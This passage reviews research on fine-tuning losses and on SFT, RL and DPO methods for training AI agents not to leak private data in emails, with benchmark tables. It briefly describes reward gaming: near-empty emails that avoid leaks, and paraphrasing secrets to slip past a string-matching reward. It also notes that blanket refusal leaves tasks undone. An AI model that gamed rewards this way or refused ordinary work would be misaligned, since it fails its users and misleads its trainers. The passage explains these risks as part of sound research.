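The table compares a token that the model finds unlikely with one that it expects.

| Probability p | Loss, α near 0 | Pull, α near 0 | Loss, α = 1 | Pull, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Under SFT, the unlikely token has nine times as much influence as the expected one. At α = 1, the two have equal influence, and tokens with a probability of 0.5 have the most.

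Which loss works better depends on how much the model already knows. Li and colleagues measured this as the average probability the model gave to the training answers before fine-tuning. The table shows one model for each of their three main subjects. In the puzzles, the model has to draw text in large letters made of keyboard characters.

| Subject and model | Average probability before training | Score after SFT | Score with α = 1 |
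|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.81 | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Medicine, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.53 | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.07 | 35.2 | 0.0 |

In maths, many of the tokens the model rated unlikely were probably not worth learning, and ignoring them helped. SFT that skipped tokens with a probability below 0.2 did slightly better still, at 38.2. In the puzzles, nearly every correct token was unlikely, so the model with α = 1 learned nothing useful. SFT also did better in seven languages in which the models were weak, including Yoruba and Nepali.

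Giving unlikely tokens less weight can also protect against wrong examples. On a set of science questions, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 95.0% after SFT and 93.4% with α = 1. After the researchers added a few wrong answers to the training data, the scores fell to 27.0% and 91.6%. The SFT score is surprisingly close to the level of guessing for so few errors, so that run may have had another problem.

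The study's only test of human preferences compared the two losses on AlpacaEval 2. The model with α = 1 won 41.0% of comparisons at 3 billion weights, 49.6% at 7 billion and 57.5% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues attribute the trend to model size, but they also used a learning rate 50 times lower for the largest model than for the smallest. They did not test bias or privacy.

When a developer uses α = 1 to teach fairness, training could focus on the wrong token. In the answer "I doubt it", for example, the three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.8 before training. Under SFT their pulls are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, so the largest is on "doubt", the word that rejects the stereotype. With α = 1 the pulls are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.16, so the largest is on "I", which also begins the bad answer.

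For a model that is already reasonably fair, the unlikely tokens may instead be oddities in the example answers, like the unusual words in Qian and colleagues' data that probably came from Alpaca. If imitating those words made the model less fair, training with α = 1 should reduce that effect. Using better examples should also work, without the risk that the model learns less from them.

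## Reinforcement learning for agents that handle private information

An AI agent that writes an email from its user's private files can leak something the recipient should not learn or omit something the recipient needs. Refusing to write the email prevents every leak but leaves the task undone, so the agent has to judge each piece of information separately.

When Li and colleagues used PPO and DPO to train models on general preferences, the models leaked slightly more. Several teams have instead rewarded privacy directly, and their models usually leak less afterwards, though they sometimes also omit more information that the task needs. It is less clear that RL is better than SFT at teaching models what to share. In the fullest comparison of the two on the same scenarios, models trained with SFT did slightly better on the kind of task they had practised, while those trained with RL leaked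 less on an unfamiliar one.

### Why an agent needs judgement

In one scenario from *PrivacyAlign*, a community organiser asks an agent to email a foundation and request a $12,500 grant for a health fair. The agent has to take the budget from the organisation's bank records, which also list its account balances. GPT-5.5 gave the budget correctly but also told the foundation that the organisation had $5,423.15 in its checking account. A rule against mentioning money would not have helped, because the email had to include other amounts from the same records.

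Telling a model to protect private information may not be enough either. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) quotes the summary of the CIMemories research, which found that models given privacy instructions tended to share everything or nothing. GPT-5's violations rose from 0.1% to 9.6% as the number of tasks grew from 1 to 40, and to 25.1% when the researchers ran each prompt five times. The model revealed different facts across runs of the same prompt.

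### Human judgements as training data

The *PrivacyAlign* dataset contains 1,350 pairs of agent responses, 200 of them for testing. Language models generated the tasks and the files that the agent consults. The researchers kept only tasks on which models leaked information, so leak rates on this test are probably higher than in everyday use.

They hired 599 people, who supplied 3,516 annotations. Each annotator marked whether either response leaked or omitted something, chose the better one and explained the choice. To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

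κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time and about omissions 75.8% of the time. They marked only 16.5% of responses as omitting something, so two people marking that share at random would agree 0.165² + 0.835² = 72.4% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was therefore only 0.12 (slight) for omissions, compared with 0.56 (moderate) for leaks.

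The annotators also never saw the agent's files, so they could spot an omission mainly when the other response included the missing fact. The data is therefore less informative about omissions than about leaks.

### The training loop

The researchers trained three small reasoning models with RL. Each training step works as follows:

1. The model writes four responses to a task.
2. A judge model compares every pair of responses in both orders, on a scale from −2 to 2. Its prompt includes the original pair of responses to that task and what the annotators wrote about them.
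3. Each response's reward is its average margin over the other three.
4. Responses that are very short or badly formatted lose points.
5. Training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely, with a small KL penalty.

The judge is a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the model is not learning from a stronger one. Without the human annotations, training with the same judge made the models worse than they were before training, which is good evidence that the annotations supplied the useful information.

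Step 4 penalizes short responses because the model could otherwise avoid leaks by writing almost empty emails. The minimum length is half the average length of the two original responses, and a response below it loses up to 4 points. If the originals average 160 words, the minimum is 80, and a 20-word email is 75% below it and loses 3 points. Since it can earn at most 2 points from the comparisons, its reward cannot exceed −1. The penalty depends only on length, so the judge still has to detect when an 80-word email leaves out the main point.

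### Fewer leaks, but many incomplete emails

The table shows the percentage of responses with each fault under the ordinary prompt. It includes models trained with the string-matching reward of CI-RL, an earlier method described in the next part.

| Model and reward | Leaks | Omits | Neither fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before | 63.0 | 49.4 | 18.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, string matching | 45.2 | 54.4 | 24.1 |
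| Qwen3-4B, annotations | 40.8 | 51.9 | 27.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 74.6 | 41.2 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, string matching | 42.9 | 54.2 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, annotations | 41.2 | 48.8 | 28.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before | 56.1 | 53.4 | 19.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, string matching | 38.3 | 61.5 | 21.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, annotations | 28.6 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| GPT-5.5, no extra training | 23.3 | 18.3 | 63.2 |

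Training with the annotations more than doubled the share of Qwen3-8B's responses that were complete and leaked no private details, mainly because the model leaked less often. The share of responses that leaked nothing rose from 25.4% to 58.8%. Among those responses, the proportion that were also complete fell slightly, from 52% to 48%, compared with 82% for GPT-5.5.

For a second reward in the same study, the researchers trained a reward model on the annotators' preferences and leak labels but left out the omission labels, which they considered too rare to be useful. After training with this reward, which gave omissions less weight, Qwen3-8B omitted something in 59.3% of its responses, and only 18.4% had neither a leak nor an omission.

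GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the test responses and were given the annotations in their prompts. GPT-5.5 therefore helped grade its own responses, which may have raised its score, though probably not by enough to explain its 35-point lead over Qwen3-8B.

The advantage over string matching is less certain. It was 2.4 points for Qwen3-8B, or about five of the 200 tasks, and 10.7 points for Nemotron. However, the string-matching models were trained on CI-RL's own scenarios, which resemble the test less, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training data.

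The gains were also smaller on PrivacyLens, the benchmark on which Goel and colleagues found large losses after harmless fine-tuning. Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49.3% to 38.3%, but Qwen3-8B's fell only from 57.4% to 55.0%. Both models became more helpful. PrivacyLens is an imperfect check because some of its labels mark requested information as secret. In one task, a user asks the agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation, and the labels mark her available dates as sensitive.

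*PrivacyAlign*'s main results include no SFT baseline, so they do not show that RL works better than SFT. A simple baseline would be SFT on the responses that most annotators considered free of both faults.

### Rewards based on lists

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced CI-RL. Each of its 729 synthetic scenarios lists the items that a response should include and the items that it should withhold. A program searches the response for these strings and calculates

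reward = allowed items present / all allowed items − disallowed items present / all disallowed items

A response that includes three of the four allowed items and one of the five disallowed items scores 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. Sharing everything and sharing nothing both score 0.

This reward takes little compute and needs no judge, but it checks wording instead of meaning. A model can avoid the penalty by paraphrasing a secret, and it loses credit if it paraphrases a fact that it should include. *PrivacyAlign* also reports that the two lists contradict each other in 5.1% of the scenarios. In a hotel booking, for instance, "250 attendees" is on both. CI-RL still reduced leaks in all three models in the table above, though omissions rose in all three.

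*PrivAct* uses DPO instead of RL. It builds a system of three agents, in which one drafts a message, one criticises it and one revises it. A judge model scores the final message for leaks and helpfulness. If L is the share of secret items leaked and H is helpfulness from 0 to 1, the score in the main experiments is

−min(√L + H², 1) if anything leaks, and b + (1 − b)H² if nothing does.

A helpful message that leaks private information can score lower than an unhelpful one, so the system cannot make up for a leak by being useful. Final messages that score at least 0.5 become preferred examples for DPO, and the rest become rejected examples.

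The setting b determines how unhelpful a safe message can be and still count as preferred. Helpfulness has four levels, from "poor" (0) to "excellent" (1), so the formula gives the lowest level that passes. The table shows this level alongside the results for Llama 3.1 8B on 99 PrivacyLens scenarios.

| b | Lowest level that passes | Leaks | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 9.7% | 0.710 |
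| 0 | Excellent | 12.1% | 0.822 |
| 0.3 | Good | 9.6% | 0.775 |
| 0.45 | Unsatisfactory | 6.3% | 0.737 |
| 0.5 | Poor | 4.5% | 0.638 |

At b = 0.45, the model leaked less and was slightly more helpful than before training. At b = 0.5, even a useless message counted as a good example if it leaked nothing, and the model became less helpful than it was before training.

The results also depend on the judge. For Mistral 7B with b = 0.3, helpfulness rose slightly, from 0.838 to 0.863, when the original judge, an untrained copy of the same model, scored the responses. When GPT-4o scored them, helpfulness fell from 0.708 to 0.472, although leaks still declined. The gains on ConfAIde were also uneven. In free responses, Mistral revealed secrets less often, but Qwen3-4B revealed them slightly more often.

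*PrivAct* compares its method with privacy prompts and with agents that filter information, but not with SFT. Two other studies include SFT models trained on the same scenarios as their RL models.

### SFT and RL on legal cases

*Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to decide whether a law permits an event, prohibits it or does not apply. The laws were the GDPR (the EU's data protection law), HIPAA (the US law on medical privacy) and the EU AI Act. The paper first used SFT on about 5,000 solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, keeping only those that passed a check. It then ran PPO on the same cases, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one.

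The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three laws.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After SFT and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker-7B | 79.7 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 40.2 | 61.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.2 | 79.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.6 | 85.8 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 69.4 | 71.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9 | 88.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.9 | 87.7 | 87.8 |

SFT accounted for most of the improvement in six of the seven models. Adding PPO clearly helped two small models, made little difference in most of the others and lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 1.5 points. PPO improved OpenThinker, the main model, by 0.9 points, which corresponds to about four more correct verdicts out of roughly 1,270. It helped OpenThinker more on questions about who sent, received or was the subject of the information. Accuracy on those questions rose from 60.7% to 71.8% after SFT and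 to 75.3% after PPO.

This comparison measures only what PPO adds to SFT. Hu and colleagues also ran PPO on Qwen2.5-7B without SFT first, which raised its accuracy on the AI Act from 47.2% to 67.5%. OpenThinker went from 70.5% to 84.3% after SFT. The legal test also requires only a verdict, which may not predict what a model would put in an email.

### SFT and RL on messages

*It Takes Two* (2026) provides a more relevant comparison because its models write the messages. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, trained seven models on CI-RL's scenarios. For SFT, the models imitated responses from a larger model that was given explanations of what to share and what to withhold. For RL, the researchers used GRPO with the CI-RL reward. Both methods used LoRA and up to 30 passes through the scenarios.

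Each cell gives the percentage of responses before training, after SFT and after RL, in that order.

| Model | Leaked nothing | Omitted nothing | Neither fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3 / 66.9 / 73.7 | 68.2 / 64.4 / 61.1 | 23.3 / 43.0 / 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2 / 77.0 / 83.3 | 52.6 / 67.7 / 78.4 | 34.8 / 54.3 / 64.4 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 62.5 / 79.5 / 65.5 | 56.4 / 55.9 / 58.6 | 33.4 / 43.8 / 35.6 |
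| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 58.1 / 69.9 / 69.0 | 65.8 / 60.3 / 63.0 | 36.2 / 40.0 / 45.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.5 / 77.8 / 79.5 | 55.9 / 62.2 / 62.7 | 18.4 / 48.5 / 47.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 43.8 / 64.1 / 57.5 | 68.5 / 58.9 / 58.9 | 27.4 / 32.3 / 30.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32.9 / 70.7 / 41.1 | 75.3 / 59.2 / 67.7 | 26.0 / 43.3 / 26.9 |

Averaged over the seven models, the share of responses with neither fault rose from 28.5% to 43.6% after SFT and to 41.8% after RL. SFT did better in four models and RL in three. Judging by the percentages, the test appears to have used only about 73 scenarios with five responses each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. The larger differences were mixed, with RL 10 points ahead in Llama and SFT 16 points ahead in Qwen3-4B.

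RL had an advantage on PrivacyLens, which none of the models had trained on. The "adjusted" leak rate counts leaks only among helpful responses, and helpfulness is scored from 0 to 3.

| Model | Leaks (%) | Adjusted leaks (%) | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 / 45.4 / 40.0 | 49.4 / 44.4 / 43.2 | 2.45 / 2.47 / 2.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.0 / 26.0 / 21.3 | 35.0 / 29.7 / 32.4 | 1.53 / 1.74 / 1.27 |
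| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 25.8 / 29.4 / 28.2 | 44.8 / 48.0 / 46.6 | 1.22 / 1.32 / 1.40 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 56.6 / 56.0 / 53.8 | 58.1 / 57.6 / 54.4 | 2.59 / 2.55 / 2.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 47.9 / 39.4 / 36.7 | 50.5 / 41.0 / 39.6 | 2.02 / 1.95 / 1.98 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 27.4 / 34.9 / 25.8 | 44.6 / 46.6 / 42.4 | 1.36 / 1.69 / 1.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 / 40.8 / 37.9 | 52.2 / 52.9 / 55.1 | 1.89 / 1.86 / 1.71 |

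All seven models leaked private information less often after RL than after SFT, with average leak rates of 34.8% and 38.8%. SFT did not change the average leak rate from its starting level. But the SFT models were more helpful on average, and unhelpful responses are less likely to contain leaks. When adjusted for helpfulness, the average leak rates were much closer, at 44.8% after RL and 45.7% after SFT.

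The adjusted rate also changes how a result looks in *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which tests MOSAIC, a training method for agents that use tools. MOSAIC lowered Phi-4's leak rate on PrivacyLens from 38% to 32%, but the adjusted rate only fell from 42% to 41%, and helpfulness dropped from 2.61 to 2.27. Most of the apparent privacy gain came with less helpful responses.

Neither table shows the effect of the training objective alone, because the SFT models learned from a larger model that had read explanations, while the RL models received one number per response. *It Takes Two* also presents SFT and RL as baselines for its method, SELFCI, so the researchers had less reason to find the best settings for either.

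### Feedback on the model's own words

SELFCI combines features of both methods. As in RL, the model writes its own responses, but as in SFT, it gets feedback on every token. The feedback comes from two copies of the model. One has read explanations of why certain items belong in the message, and the other has read why the remaining items do not. Training moves the model towards tokens that both copies consider likely:

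target probability ∝ √(p_allow × p_disallow)

Suppose the next word in the grant email could be "budget" or "balance". The first copy gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0.5 and 0.01, with the rest shared among all other words. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the target is 0.64 for "budget" and 0.08 for "balance". The second copy's low probability for "balance" is enough to make the private detail unlikely.

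SELFCI had the highest share of responses with neither fault in all seven models, averaging 53.9%. On CIMemories, the share of private facts that Qwen3-4B-Instruct revealed at least once over 48 tasks was about 26% before training and 21% after RL, but below 5% after SELFCI.

Further runs with Qwen3-4B-Instruct suggest why. When it imitated finished responses from a larger model, 40.0% of its own responses had neither fault. The figure was 51.2% when the larger model instead gave feedback on each token Qwen wrote. Imitating a fixed set of responses that Qwen had written with the explanations in its prompt gave only 38.1%, so using examples in the model's own style was not enough. The benefit seems to come from correcting what the model writes as it changes during training, although imitation and feedback also used different losses.
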